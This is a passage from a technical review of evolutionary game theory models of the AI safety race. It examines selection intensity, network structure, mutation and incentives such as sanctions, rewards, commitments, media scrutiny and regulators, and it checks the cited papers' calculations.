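Cimpeanu and colleagues used summed payoffs and a β of 1 on every structure, so selection was about 25 times as strong in their well-mixed population as on their grid. In early races this hardly matters, since developers nearly always copy the better strategy. In late races, an unsafe developer keeps the worse strategy in about one in eight comparisons on the grid, but almost never in the well-mixed population. The close match they found between the two structures could therefore hide a small effect of the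 grid.

They chose a β of 1 partly because it agrees with laboratory experiments. One of these, *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), found a value of 1.20, but that value is specific to the experiment's payoffs. It is little guide to the right β for a race in which the payoffs are in different units and one game can be worth 75.

The value of β can be misleading on its own. In their model of media scrutiny, *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) also use a β of 1 and call it strong selection. Safety lowers an AI creator's payoff by 0.1 per game. If users treat a safe and an unsafe creator alike, the safe one therefore earns 0.1 less and copies the other with probability 0.525, barely more than chance. This calculation follows their formula, which compares average payoffs, but they also describe players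 as accumulating payoffs over many games. If totals were compared instead, they would differ by 10 with 100 users, and copying would be practically certain.

Selection intensity also changes how much time a well-mixed population spends safe. In the late example with *c* = 1, *p_fo* = 0.3 and *p_r* = 0.5, safety is better in every respect. With 100 developers, averaged payoffs and very rare mutation, the population is safe practically all the time at β = 1, 94% of the time at β = 0.1 and 57% of the time at β = 0.01. The boundaries are the same in all three cases, but under weaker selection developers adopt the worse strategy by chance more often.

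### How selection intensity changes the game on a network

On networks, β can change the kind of outcome as well as how noisy it is. Pinheiro, Santos and Pacheco (2012) studied this in *How selection pressure changes the nature of social dilemmas in structured populations*, using a prisoner's dilemma among 1,000 agents with four links on average. For each share of cooperators, they calculated how much more likely the next change was to add a cooperator than to remove one, and averaged the result over many runs. Cooperation tends to spread where this average is positive. The pattern of averages across all shares shows which game would produce the same behaviour in a well-mixed population.

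Two cooperators earned 1 each, and two defectors earned nothing. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned λ and the cooperator 1 − λ. On random networks where everyone had four links, with λ = 1.01, defectors took over when the selection intensity β was below about 0.3, as they would in a well-mixed population. Between about 0.3 and 50, cooperators and defectors persisted together, as in a snowdrift game. Above about 50, the population came close to complete defection again.

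Scale-free networks were less sensitive to the selection intensity β. With λ = 1.25, the population had a tipping point over a wide range of β, like a well-mixed population playing a stag hunt.

Cooperation still peaked at an intermediate β on both kinds of network, and on scale-free networks this was because of how much the hubs earn. Pinheiro (2015), in *Characterization of Self-organization Processes in Complex Networks*, a thesis that includes the 2012 paper, gives average payoffs for a population in which half the individuals cooperate and λ = 1.25. Cooperating hubs earned 18.3 and defecting hubs 30.6. Among individuals with few links, cooperators earned 0.84 and defectors 1.41.

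At β = 0.1, a poorly connected cooperator copies a defecting hub with probability 0.95, but a defector with equally few links with probability only 0.51. Agents therefore follow hubs reliably but respond little to small payoff differences among their less connected neighbours. At a much larger β they follow those differences too, and cooperation declines. The thesis also tested networks with more evenly distributed links, where cooperation needed a minimum β and then persisted as β increased, rather than peaking and declining.

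This mechanism might operate in the AI race, but the same thresholds do not apply. The payoff gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection is 1 in Pinheiro's game and 12.75 in the early worked example of the race, so a β of 1 in the race corresponds to a β of 12.75 in Pinheiro's game. Exploited cooperators also do much worse in the race. On the payoff scale of Pinheiro's game, they get about −3 in the early worked example, compared with −0.01 and −0.25 in the two examples above.

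Cimpeanu and colleagues ran their simulations only at β = 1, which makes nearly every comparison in an early race decisive, even between developers with few links. If the pattern holds for the race, somewhat noisier copying could produce more safety on scale-free networks than they found. It could also produce less, because safe hubs need their neighbours to copy them reliably.

### Mutation, population size and run length

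Without mutation, nothing changes in a run after one strategy has taken over. If every run ends this way, 25 runs give only 25 yes-or-no results, and near a boundary their average has a standard error of about 0.10. Two structures could therefore differ by more than 0.2 at a single setting by chance. The charts as a whole are more reliable because neighbouring settings show the same trend.

Mutation lets a population escape from a uniform state. In the media model, the equations for an infinite population led from 38.6% of starting mixes to universal defection, where creators make unsafe products and users reject them. But when Correia da Fonseca and colleagues started their agent-based simulations in that state, occasional random choices repeatedly moved the population out of it. Escape may take a long time. In the early race, an unsafe population needed roughly 10,000 generations to become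 safe.

Frequent mutation keeps bringing back the losing strategy. Suppose that unsafe development wins every comparison in a large well-mixed population. If one update in 100 is a random choice between AS and AU, about 0.5% of developers are safe at any time. If instead a quarter of all updates switch the developer to the other strategy without copying anyone, the safe share is 23%.

A mutation probability of a quarter is close to the rates observed in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, where cooperators spontaneously switched to defection with probability 0.28 and defectors to cooperation with probability 0.25. The small-mutation formulas would not apply to a population that experimented this much.

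Mutation also interacts with selection and network structure. In another chapter of the thesis, Pinheiro reports that mutation can change a prisoner's dilemma on an unequal network from a game that defectors win to one with a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors or a tipping point. Under strong selection, changing the mutation rate reduced cooperation. Networks withstood such changes best within a certain range of selection intensities, so the results of testing β at one mutation rate may not hold at another.

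Reported robustness ranges need checking against the parameters used in the simulations. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues say their results hold for β of at least 1 and mutation rates of at least 0.1. Their main simulations use a β of 1, the lower limit, but mutation rates of 0.01 for users and 0.02 for creators, well below the stated minimum. The 0.1 is probably a misprint.

In a small population, chance matters more, and safe developers face a noticeably larger share of unsafe opponents than unsafe developers do, since no developer races against itself. The effect on the early worked example, with β = 0.1, averaged payoffs and rare mutation, is as follows:

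| Developers | Population is safe half of the time at *p_r* = | Safe time rises from 1% to 99% between |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.77 and 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.76 and 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.74 and 0.93 |

An industry with five leading developers would thus need a higher risk of disaster before safety prevailed, and the change would be much more gradual. Population size also affects what counts as rare mutation. The limit is about one random choice in 460 updates for 100 developers and one in 6,900 for 1,000, so a rate low enough for 100 developers may be too high for a larger network.

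The right run length depends on whether the population will settle on one strategy or remain a lasting mixture. In *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012) found that, even without mutation, cooperators and defectors could coexist for extremely long periods on networks where everyone had the same number of links. For these networks, they ran the simulation for 10,000 generations and then averaged over another 500.

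Cimpeanu and colleagues averaged their results over the last 1,000 steps. If a step is one update, as their definition of a generation implies, those steps cover ten generations in the well-mixed population but only about one on the grid or a scale-free network. An average over one generation can't show whether the share of unsafe developers is still changing.

### A procedure for a fair comparison

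A fair comparison of structures requires equally strong selection. One way is to divide all payoffs in each race by a fixed amount, such as what a safe developer earns against another safe developer, and use the same β everywhere. At the usual values this amount is 51 in an early race and about 1 in a late one, so without rescaling, a β of 0.02 in the early race gives about the same selection strength as a β of 1 in the late race. The payoff gap between safe and unsafe developers in a half-safe population is a poor unit because it shrinks to zero at the boundary where safety becomes risk-dominant.

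β also needs to be corrected for the number of opponents. If payoffs are summed and β is 1 on a four-neighbour grid, a well-mixed population of 100 needs a β of about 0.04 to give comparable selection, because each developer plays 99 opponents instead of four. No single β can make a scale-free network comparable to the other two, since some developers have two links and others have dozens. Running the scale-free network with both summed and averaged payoffs shows how much of its effect comes from the hubs' higher total payoffs.

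The next step is to give the structures the same number of agents and the same average number of links. A well-mixed population cannot have four links per agent, but a random network in which every agent has exactly four can serve as an intermediate case. Comparing this network with the grid shows the effect of the grid's geometry, and comparing it with a scale-free network shows mainly the effect of some agents having more links than others.

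After that, only one property should change at a time. Pinheiro and Hartmann kept 1,000 agents and an average of four links per agent while gradually distributing the links more unequally, and repeated this for β from 0.01 to 100. They found that an intermediate β was best only when the links were sufficiently unequal. A study with a single β would not have shown this. As inequality increased, the result also depended more on the hubs' starting strategies. Iyer and Killingback (2016), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, compared four properties across three classes of game, on both artificial and real networks: the average number of links, how much that number varies, clustering, and whether well-connected agents tend to link to one another.

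Every structure should also have the same mutation rate, number of generations and set of starting mixes. Some runs should start with mostly safe agents and others with mostly unsafe ones, because starting only from an even split can miss tipping points. The results should list how many runs ended safe, unsafe or mixed.

A sensitivity test is most useful when it reports the value at which the conclusion changes. In the late example with *p_fo* = 0.3 and *p_r* = 0.5, the race leaves the compliance zone once the cost of safety exceeds 1.09, only 9% above the usual value. The early boundaries barely react to a change of that size, so in the early case researchers should focus on testing *s*, β and the scoring method.

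Publishing the code lets others check details that the text gets wrong or leaves out. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues published theirs, so readers should be able to tell whether their program compares totals or averages. Cimpeanu and colleagues offer theirs on request. Their printed payoff for two unsafe developers is missing a square, which in a late race with *p_fo* = 0.6 lowers the payoff from 1.28 to 0.80 before the risk of disaster. Under the printed formula, two safe developers, who earn 1 each, would do better at every disaster probability, and the zone with too much safety would disappear. Their finding that hubs turned unsafe at *p_r* = 0.1 fits the correct formula better, but only the code can confirm which formula they used.

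## Rewards, punishments, commitments and media scrutiny in well-mixed populations

A safety incentive is a change to the game's payoffs, speeds or information that is meant to make safe development spread. Fines and subsidies change payoffs, sanctions that slow developers change speeds, and news reports change what customers know. All the models below use well-mixed populations, so no agent's position makes it easier to apply an incentive or escape one.

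The calculations for the early race use the usual values, with *s* = 1.5 and no chance of being found out (*p_fo* = 0). At a disaster probability of 0.5, two safe developers each earn 51 per round, and two unsafe ones each earn 38.5. When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the safe one earns 0.6 and the unsafe one earns 76.2.

### Punishing unsafe competitors

In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, safe developers can punish unsafe ones themselves. A punisher always plays SAFE. Once its opponent has played UNSAFE, it reduces the opponent's speed by $s_\beta$ and its own by $s_\alpha$. From the second round on, the punisher moves at speed 1 − $s_\alpha$ and the unsafe developer at *s* − $s_\beta$. In practice, a company might punish a competitor by reporting its misconduct to the authorities or refusing to share knowledge with it.

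Suppose both lose the same amount of speed, and that this amount is at least *s*. Neither can then make progress, so the race never ends and nobody wins the prize. The model also assumes that a developer at a standstill earns nothing from the market. The average payoffs per round are:

| | Opponent is a punisher | Opponent is AU |
|---|---|---|
| **Punisher** | $\frac{B}{2W}+\pi_{SS}$ | $-c$ |
| **AU** | 0 | $(1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{2W}+\pi_{UU}\right)$ |

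The punisher is risk-dominant if its row adds up to more than the AU row. When the prize is large, the small terms drop out and the condition becomes

$$\frac{B}{2W}>(1-p_r)\frac{sB}{2W},\qquad\text{or}\qquad p_r>1-\frac1s$$

This is the lower boundary of the dilemma zone, so punishers are risk-dominant throughout the zone. The sanction removes the prize an unsafe developer would have won from a safe one, leaving only the comparison between two safe developers and two unsafe ones.

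At a disaster probability of 0.5, punishers still have to make up at least 44% of the population to earn more than unsafe developers. They also compete with AS developers, who are safe but never punish. In an entirely safe population there is nobody to punish, so punishers and AS developers earn the same, and AS developers can replace punishers by chance. Unsafe developers can then invade. The paper describes this cycle from unsafe developers to punishers to AS and back.

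The cycle matters a great deal when punishment is expensive. With 100 developers, rare mutation and the paper's selection intensity of 0.01, a population of only punishers and AU spends 99.6% of its time safe at *p_r* = 0.5. Once AS is available too, the same population is unsafe 99.9% of the time. Punishment works much better if it costs the punisher little:

| Sanction | Time spent unsafe at *p_r* = 0.1 | Time spent unsafe at *p_r* = 0.5 |
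|---|---|---|
| None | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |
| Both developers stop ($s_\alpha=s_\beta=1.5$) | Practically 100% | 99.9% |
| Cheap and effective ($s_\alpha=0.3$, $s_\beta=1$) | 12% | 3% |

Equal sanctions that only slow the race have a weaker effect. If both developers lose speed $s_\alpha$, which is less than *s*, the race lasts *r* = (*W* − $s_\alpha$)/(*s* − $s_\alpha$) rounds, and punishers are risk-dominant against AU when

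$$p_r>1-\frac{1}{s+2W/r}\approx1-\frac{1}{3s-2s_\alpha}$$

(The paper prints 2*Wr*, but its own derivation gives 2*W*/*r*.) For *s* = 1.5, the boundary falls from 0.78 without sanctions to 0.60 when both slow by 1, and to 0.33 when both stop.

The unsafe developer still wins all of these slower races, and its payoff falls only because the model spreads the prize over more rounds. If developers cared about their total earnings from the race, slowing both equally would change nothing until they stopped completely. A sanction that slows the punisher much less than the unsafe developer can still work, because it can change who wins. With $s_\alpha$ = 0.3 and $s_\beta$ = 1, the punisher moves at 0.7 and the unsafe developer at 0.5, so the punisher overtakes it and wins.

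### Over-regulation, and why rewards avoid it

At a disaster probability of 0.1, two unsafe developers earn 69.3 each, compared with 51 for two safe ones, so the race is in the innovation zone. But when a punisher uses the sanction that takes little from the punisher, it earns 71.5 against an unsafe opponent, which earns only 1.7. Developers copy the punisher, and the population ends up safe 88% of the time. The paper calls this over-regulation, because a sanction that works in the dilemma zone also suppresses risk-taking where it yields higher payoffs.

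Whether that is a loss depends on who bears the cost of a disaster. Safety costs each developer 18.3 per round, or about 1,220 over the 67 rounds of an unsafe race, and removes a 10% chance of disaster. If a disaster cost outsiders more than about 12,200, or 1.2 times the prize, society as a whole would be better off with safe development. The model omits costs to outsiders, so the warnings about over-regulation drawn from it apply to technologies whose failures mainly hurt their developers.

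The paper also tests a rewarding strategy, which always plays SAFE and raises the speed of a safe opponent by $s_\beta$, at a cost of $s_\alpha$ to its own speed. It might share knowledge or staff, for example. Rewarders are risk-dominant against AU when

$$p_r>1-\frac{1+s_\beta-s_\alpha}{3s}$$

so a reward must add more speed than it costs, whereas punishment can help even when it costs the punisher as much speed as it takes from the opponent. With $s_\alpha$ = 1.5 and $s_\beta$ = 3, one of the paper's examples, the boundary falls from 0.78 to 0.44.

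Two rewarders speed each other up and earn 126 each. When an AS developer meets a rewarder, it earns 401 because it accepts the help and gives none, while the rewarder earns 1. AS therefore always displaces rewarders, which remain rare but can help a population move out of unsafe development. In the dilemma zone, punishment reduced unsafe development at least as much as rewards did, except when giving a reward slowed the rewarder a lot and sped up the recipient by much more.

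Rewards did not cause over-regulation, because they do not change an unsafe developer's speed. Even if rewarders take over in the innovation zone, AS replaces them, and AU then replaces AS. The paper concludes that rewards are the safer choice while the risk is unknown, and that sanctions may work better once a technology is known to be dangerous.

This conclusion treats unsafe development as the desired outcome in the innovation zone, even though effective rewards change what developers can earn there. Two rewarders earn 126 each, well above the 69.3 that two unsafe developers earn when the probability of disaster is 0.1. If rewarders could keep AS players from exploiting them, developers would do better by helping each other than by taking risks.

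When all four strategies were available, the results were close to those with punishment alone. Punishers accept rewards without returning them, as AS does, so they also displace rewarders. Developers left to organise their own incentives would therefore be more likely to end up with sanctions than mutual help, even though the paper considers sanctions the riskier choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is.

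### Punishing only those who break a promise

A regulator could avoid over-regulation by sanctioning unsafe development only in the dilemma zone, but it would need to know the speed and disaster risk of each technology in advance. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose a rule that does not require this knowledge. Before a race, two developers can promise each other to be safe. The promise holds only if both make it, and only a developer that breaks it risks a sanction. There are five strategies:

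| Strategy | Promises to be safe? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing pledger | Yes | Safe if the other side also promises, otherwise unsafe; punishes a broken promise |
| Non-punishing pledger | Yes | The same, but never punishes |
| Promise-breaker | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |
| Independent safe developer | No | Always safe |

A pledger that meets an open risk-taker has no agreement, so it is unsafe too. This protects it from exploitation, and the two split the prize like any other unsafe pair. Leaving out the cost of making a promise, the payoffs with the cheap sanction are:

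| Pair | Each earns at *p_r* = 0.1 | Each earns at *p_r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two punishing pledgers | 51 | 51 |
| Punishing pledger and open risk-taker | 69.3 | 38.5 |
| Two open risk-takers | 69.3 | 38.5 |

An open risk-taker gets the same payoff against a pledger as against another open risk-taker. A pledger also earns that amount against a risk-taker, so the choice between the strategies depends only on whether two pledgers earn more than two risk-takers. In the simplified early race, they do when *p_r* is above 1 − 1/*s*. Pledging therefore spreads above the same threshold at which safety gives developers a higher payoff, and the dilemma between these two strategies disappears. If the sanction applied to everyone, by contrast, an open risk-taker that met a punisher would earn only 1.7 even at *p_r* = 0.1.

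Commitments are most vulnerable to promise-breakers. If punishment reduces the punisher's speed by $s_\alpha$ = 0.3 and the promise-breaker's by $s_\beta$ = 1, the promise-breaker loses the race and gains nothing by cheating. If both lose the same amount of speed ($s_\alpha$ = $s_\beta$ = 1), the punisher comes to a halt and the promise-breaker still wins. In a direct comparison, promise-breakers then have the advantage at disaster probabilities below about 0.6. Pledgers who don't punish add to the problem because they leave enforcement to others.

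Han and colleagues calculated how often each strategy appears among 100 developers under rare mutation, with β = 1. Open risk-takers were most common at low disaster probabilities, punishing pledgers in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and independent safe developers at higher probabilities. Using promises, rather than punishing all unsafe developers, prevented over-regulation when punishers lost little by punishing. When they lost a lot, it reduced unsafe development in the dilemma zone, though some promise-breakers remained. Results were similar with β at 0.1 and 10, and when pledgers stayed safe even without an agreement.

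They also tested an outside institution that slows down developers who break their promises, so no developer has to bear the burden of enforcement. This also prevented over-regulation, whereas sanctioning every unsafe developer caused it. Halving the sanction from 1 to 0.5 weakened its effect in the dilemma zone.

The arrangement relies on developers being unsafe whenever their competitor refuses to promise. This protects a pledger's chance of winning, but it exposes everyone outside the race to two unsafe developers instead of one. The arrangement also requires each developer to know whether its competitor has promised and whether it has kept its word. The model assumes that punishers get this information without any reduction in their payoff.

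### When journalists inform the customers

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues study an incentive that works through customers. In their introduction, they cite the example of Google, which changed its AI search summaries in 2024 after news outlets reported one that recommended adding glue to pizza sauce. In their model, which has no race, AI creators make safe or unsafe products and users decide whether to adopt them. Creators and users form separate populations, and agents copy only members of their own population.

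A user either always adopts a creator's product, never adopts it, or follows one of two kinds of media. Good media cost the user $c_i$, investigate the creator, and identify its strategy correctly with probability $q_m$. Bad media are free, but their reports are no more accurate than a coin toss. A user gains $b_u$ from adopting a safe product and loses $c_u$ from adopting an unsafe one. A creator gains $b_c$ from each adoption, and making the product safe costs it $c_c$ whether or not the user adopts.

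| User's strategy | User's payoff, safe creator | User's payoff, unsafe creator | Safe creator's payoff | Unsafe creator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | $-c_c$ | 0 |
| Always adopt | $b_u$ | $-c_u$ | $b_c-c_c$ | $b_c$ |
| Follow bad media | $0.5b_u$ | $-0.5c_u$ | $0.5b_c-c_c$ | $0.5b_c$ |
| Follow good media | $q_mb_u-c_i$ | $-(1-q_m)c_u-c_i$ | $q_mb_c-c_c$ | $(1-q_m)b_c$ |

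Only followers of good media treat safe and unsafe creators differently. If they make up a share *g* of users, safety pays a creator when

$$g\,(2q_m-1)\,b_c>c_c$$

The standard values are $b_u$ = $b_c$ = 0.4, $c_u$ = 0.8, $c_i$ = $c_c$ = 0.1 and $q_m$ = 0.9. At these values, 31% of users must follow good media for safety to have the higher payoff. If the cost of safety is 0.25, the required share is 78%, and if it is above 0.32, safety has the lower payoff even when all users follow good media.

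Users benefit from buying good media reports only while between 41% and 82% of creators are safe. Below that range, users do better by refusing every product, and above it, by adopting every product. As media scrutiny makes more creators safe, users stop paying for reports and adopt blindly, so unsafe creators return and reports become valuable again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues saw this cycle in both the replicator equations and simulations.

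Their measure of success, η, is the average of the share of creators who are safe and the share of users who adopt. When the replicator equations started from equal shares of every strategy, cooperation survived up to a report cost of about 0.35 and a safety cost of about 0.25. It also collapsed if reports were too inaccurate, and higher costs required more accurate reports.

The limit of 0.35 is hard to reconcile with the payoff table. At an accuracy of 0.9, a good report is worth at most 0.21 to a user, whatever the share of safe creators. If it costs more than that, users do better against both kinds of creator with some mixture of always adopting and never adopting, so good media should lose their followers. By the same calculation, a report that costs 0.1 must be right at least 69% of the time to be worth buying.

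The simulations had 100 users and 50 creators, with β = 1 and occasional mutation. Each ran for 500 generations, and each data point is an average of 100 runs. They produced the same pattern as the equations, with more gradual transitions. The two methods differ more in how sensitive they are to the starting mix. With a safety cost of 0.2 and a report cost of 0.05, the equations led to lasting cycles when half the creators started safe, but to complete collapse when 45% did. Across 1,172,286 starting mixes, η averaged 0.54.

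The payoffs suggest how the simulated populations escaped from a state in which no creator was safe and nobody adopted a product. When a report costs 0.05, buying one gives a higher payoff than refusing every product once about 30% of creators are safe. Chance alone can make that many of the 50 creators safe if the program compares average payoffs, because selection among creators is then very weak. Escape would be less likely with a larger population or stronger selection, so the simulations give only limited reassurance that an industry that starts out unsafe would become safe.

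Unlike the media in the model, real outlets may be biased for or against AI, and users hear from several at once. These differences could matter. The model also covers only harm to the person using the product. If a product harms other people, its users have less reason to pay for a warning.

### Regulators with incentives of their own

Fines only work if someone enforces them, and *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models regulators who choose their strategies too. Each game involves one user, one creator and one regulator, drawn from separate populations of 100. Safety costs the creator 0.5, and an enforcing regulator fines an unsafe creator 1.5. Regulators receive 4 whenever the user adopts the creator's AI system, but they pay to enforce the rules.

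In the basic version, a regulator receives the same income whether or not it enforces the rules. Not enforcing is always cheaper, so enforcement disappears, however large the fine. Users then either avoid AI or adopt it anyway if even an unsafe product benefits them somewhat.

Alalawi and colleagues first try paying regulators for each unsafe creator they catch. This creates a cycle, because regulators have nobody to catch once all creators are safe. In one example, enforcement costs 0.5, and catching an unsafe creator earns a regulator 1.5 after the cost of punishing it. If everyone adopts, regulators do better by enforcing when more than a third of creators are unsafe, and creators do better by being safe when more than a third of regulators enforce. The shares of unsafe creators and enforcing regulators keep cycling around one third.

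Their other solution is for users to adopt only when the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that stops enforcing then loses its income of 4 as well as the bonus for catching someone. If enforcement costs 0.5, it is worthwhile once one user in eight adopts on this condition, even when all creators are safe. If enforcement costs 5, which is more than the income it protects, regulators stop enforcing unless the bonus is high, and the users who set this condition do not adopt.

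Users also need to learn which regulators are doing their job. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add commentators who can investigate either creators or regulators, and who have interests of their own. An accurate report earns a commentator a reputational benefit, and a wrong one costs it some reputation. When users follow the reports, investigating pays if

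$$p_w\,(b_I+c_w)>c_I$$

where $p_w$ is the probability that a report without investigation is wrong, $b_I$ the benefit of being right, $c_w$ the cost of being wrong and $c_I$ the cost of investigating. If uninvestigated reports are wrong half the time and an investigation costs 5, the benefit and the penalty must add up to more than 10. If an investigation costs 0.5, they only need to exceed 1.

Accurate reports about creators largely replaced formal regulation. Users avoided unsafe products, creators became safe, and regulators did little because there was little unsafe behaviour to catch. Reports about regulators instead made enforcement more common, which kept formal regulation in place. Balabanova and colleagues conclude that whether either approach works depends largely on the cost of investigation, so they recommend transparency for developers and regulators as well as for AI systems.

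### Users who check for themselves

Users may also check products directly. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models a user and a creator who meet for ten rounds, and defines trust as checking less often. Some users always adopt and some never do. Others check after every round and stop adopting if the product was unsafe. The last two types also start by checking every round, but one reduces its checking to a quarter of the time after three safe rounds, and the other does so after three unsafe rounds.

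An adopted product earns its creator 4 per round, safety costs 0.5, and the weakest penalty for an unsafe product is 0.1. Under that penalty, an unsafe creator averages 3.9 per round from a user who always adopts, but only 0.39 from one who checks, because it sells to that user only once in ten rounds. A safe creator earns 3.5 from either. If all users adopt at first, safety becomes the better choice for creators once about 11% of users check.

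It is hard to keep even that many users checking, because a user who always adopts benefits from other users' checks without doing any. In the replicator equations with the penalty of 0.1, creators became entirely safe when the checking cost was 0.1. Safety rose and fell in cycles at a cost of 0.5 and collapsed at a cost of 1. Agents that learned by trial and error instead of copying others maintained safety at somewhat higher checking costs, because some of them kept trying different strategies.

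A penalty larger than the cost of safety is essential only when everyone adopts without checking. Bashir and colleagues argue that good outcomes require both such a penalty and low checking costs, but their example with the lowest checking cost reached full safety with a penalty one fifth of the cost of safety.

### What counts as success

In each of these models, the ranking of incentives can depend on which outcome is measured. Bashir and colleagues found three stable long-run outcomes: unsafe products that nobody uses, unsafe products that everybody uses, and safe products that everybody uses. The last two are equally good if judged by adoption alone. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues' η is 0.5 both when everybody adopts unsafe products and when all products are safe but nobody adopts them. Their average of 0.54 could therefore correspond to very different levels of safety.

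*Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) defines social welfare, a broader measure, as the total payoff of all players minus what an outside institution spends on the incentive. A reward may cost the institution more than it is worth to the recipient, for example because of administrative costs. Punishing a player also costs money, and it lowers that player's payoff without raising anyone else's.

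Under their definition, the early race has a clear conflict at a disaster probability of 0.5. An institution that pays every safe developer 35 per round has the same effect on behaviour as one that lowers every unsafe developer's payoff by 35, because both change the difference between safe and unsafe payoffs by the same amount. With 100 developers, β = 0.1 and rare mutation, the population is almost always safe under either measure. The amounts below are per developer per round.

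| Policy and outcome | Safe developers | Developer's payoff | Institution's cost | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 0% | 38.5 | 0 | 38.5 |
| Reward of 35, no waste | 100% | 86 | 35 | 51 |
| Reward of 35, with 30% of spending lost | 100% | 86 | 50 | 36 |
| Punishment of 35, everyone becomes safe | 100% | 51 | 0 | 51 |
| Punishment of 35, everyone stays unsafe | 0% | 3.5 | 35 | −31.5 |

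The wasteful reward makes every developer safe and more than doubles their payoffs, but welfare is lower than with no incentive.

Punishment looks better here because it costs nothing once everyone complies. But if fewer than about 23% of developers are safe at the start, strong selection keeps the population unsafe under either policy. The institution then keeps paying to punish everyone, whereas rewards would cost nothing because no one would qualify for them. The table also omits the cost of inspections, which a real regulator has to pay for even when nobody breaks the rules. In Alalawi and colleagues' model, that cost was enough to end enforcement.

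Han, Duong and Perc reached a more favourable view of rewards from a prisoner's dilemma among 50 agents. When agents punished or rewarded each other, punishment usually produced more cooperation but lower welfare. Welfare was lower partly because both sides lose from a punishment, while a reward adds to welfare whenever the recipient gains more than the giver loses. When an institution provided the incentives, equally strong rewards and punishments produced the same level of cooperation, but welfare was positive over a much wider range with rewards. When rewards were wasteful, welfare was highest at a moderate reward size, where many agents still defected.

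Aiming for welfare can also change how much an institution should spend. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) reports a significant gap between the incentive cost per person that maximises welfare and the one that achieves cooperation most cheaply. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) explains this gap. The cheapest way to reach a target level of cooperation is to pay the smallest reward that achieves it. But if recipients gain more than one unit from each unit spent, larger rewards tend to raise welfare even after the target has been reached, without necessarily increasing cooperation.

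Most studies of institutional incentives still aim to maximize cooperation or minimize cost, according to *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026). For AI safety, the welfare measure must also include harm to outsiders, because the race model includes only developers' payoffs. In the table above, a disaster that cost outsiders 1,000 would lower the welfare of the unsafe population by 7.5 per developer per round, from 38.5 to 31. The wasteful reward, with a welfare of 36, would then be better than no incentive.

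## Incentives on lattices and networks

In a well-mixed population every developer has the same position, so a regulator can only decide how much to spend and which behaviour to reward or punish. On a lattice or network it can also target developers by their position. It might pay the best-connected ones to be safe, or support a safe developer only while most of its neighbours are unsafe. Because developers copy their neighbours, a well-placed payment could also change the behaviour of many developers who aren't paid.

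### Fixing the hubs on safety

Cimpeanu and colleagues tested the first idea on their scale-free networks of 1,000 developers. They added committed safe developers, who play AS whatever they earn. Other developers can still race against them and copy them. They started with the most-linked developer and worked down through the top 10%.

| Race | *p_r* | Pays developers better | Effect of committing the hubs |
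|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 | Safe | Safety rises sharply, then levels off |
| Early | 0.1 | Unsafe | Unsafe development declines gradually |
| Late (*p_fo* = 0.6) | 0.3 | Safe | One committed developer usually makes everyone safe |
| Late (*p_fo* = 0.6) | 0.1 | Unsafe | One committed developer usually makes everyone safe |

In the early dilemma zone, most of the gain in safety came from committing the hubs. Committing the next best-connected developers added less, and further commitments achieved little. The effect was larger on DMS networks, which have many triangles. Cimpeanu and colleagues checked that position mattered, and not just the number of commitments, by committing the same developers in reverse order. With the largest hubs left until last, the sharp early rise in safety disappeared.

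The star from the section on scale-free networks shows why the two early cases differ. Suppose a committed safe hub has 20 safe neighbours and a link to an unsafe hub whose other neighbours are all unsafe. At *p_r* = 0.5, the unsafe hub needs at least 25 such neighbours to earn more than the safe one. At *p_r* = 0.1 it needs only 13, so many more unsafe hubs can resist. Cimpeanu and colleagues therefore consider committed hubs a fairly safe choice when nobody knows the risk, because they help a lot where safety is needed and do less damage where it isn't.

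That argument fails in the late regime, where a single committed developer at the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, was enough to make everyone safe in most runs. A safe developer earns 2.04 per round from an unsafe opponent in this race, so a safe hub with 63 unsafe neighbours earns about 128, while a neighbour with two links earns about 2. The neighbours copy the hub, which then earns 63, still more than any unsafe rival with fewer than about 55 links earns at *p_r* = 0.1. Once everyone is safe, developers earn about 13% less than if they were all unsafe.

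Committed hubs may look more powerful in these runs than they are, partly because about half of the developers start out safe. In an early race at *p_r* = 0.5 where everyone else is unsafe, a committed hub with 20 links earns 36. A neighbour with one other link earns 113.85, so it has no reason to copy the hub. A hub with 63 links, about the largest to expect in a network of this size, earns 113.4. A few neighbours would copy it by chance, and each one that did would add 49.2 to its income. So in an industry that is already unsafe, probably only the very largest hub could start a shift to safety without help.

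The runs also summed payoffs over links. If the program averages them instead, a committed safe hub never earns more than 51 at *p_r* = 0.5, while its two-link unsafe neighbour earns 56.9. The neighbour would not copy the hub, so the early effect should largely vanish if each extra competitor does not bring a developer extra income.

### Why commitment does little in a well-mixed population

Cimpeanu and colleagues also made 10% of a well-mixed population committed developers and measured safety among the rest. Safety barely changed, and they report nearly identical results for lattices. They suggest that committed developers would matter only at a much lower β, or with mutation and more randomness in general.

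A short calculation shows how much lower. Let *z* be the share of committed safe developers, *x* the share of all safe developers, and *g* the amount by which unsafe developers out-earn safe ones. In a large population, the numbers switching each way balance when

$$x=\frac{z}{1-e^{-\beta g}}$$

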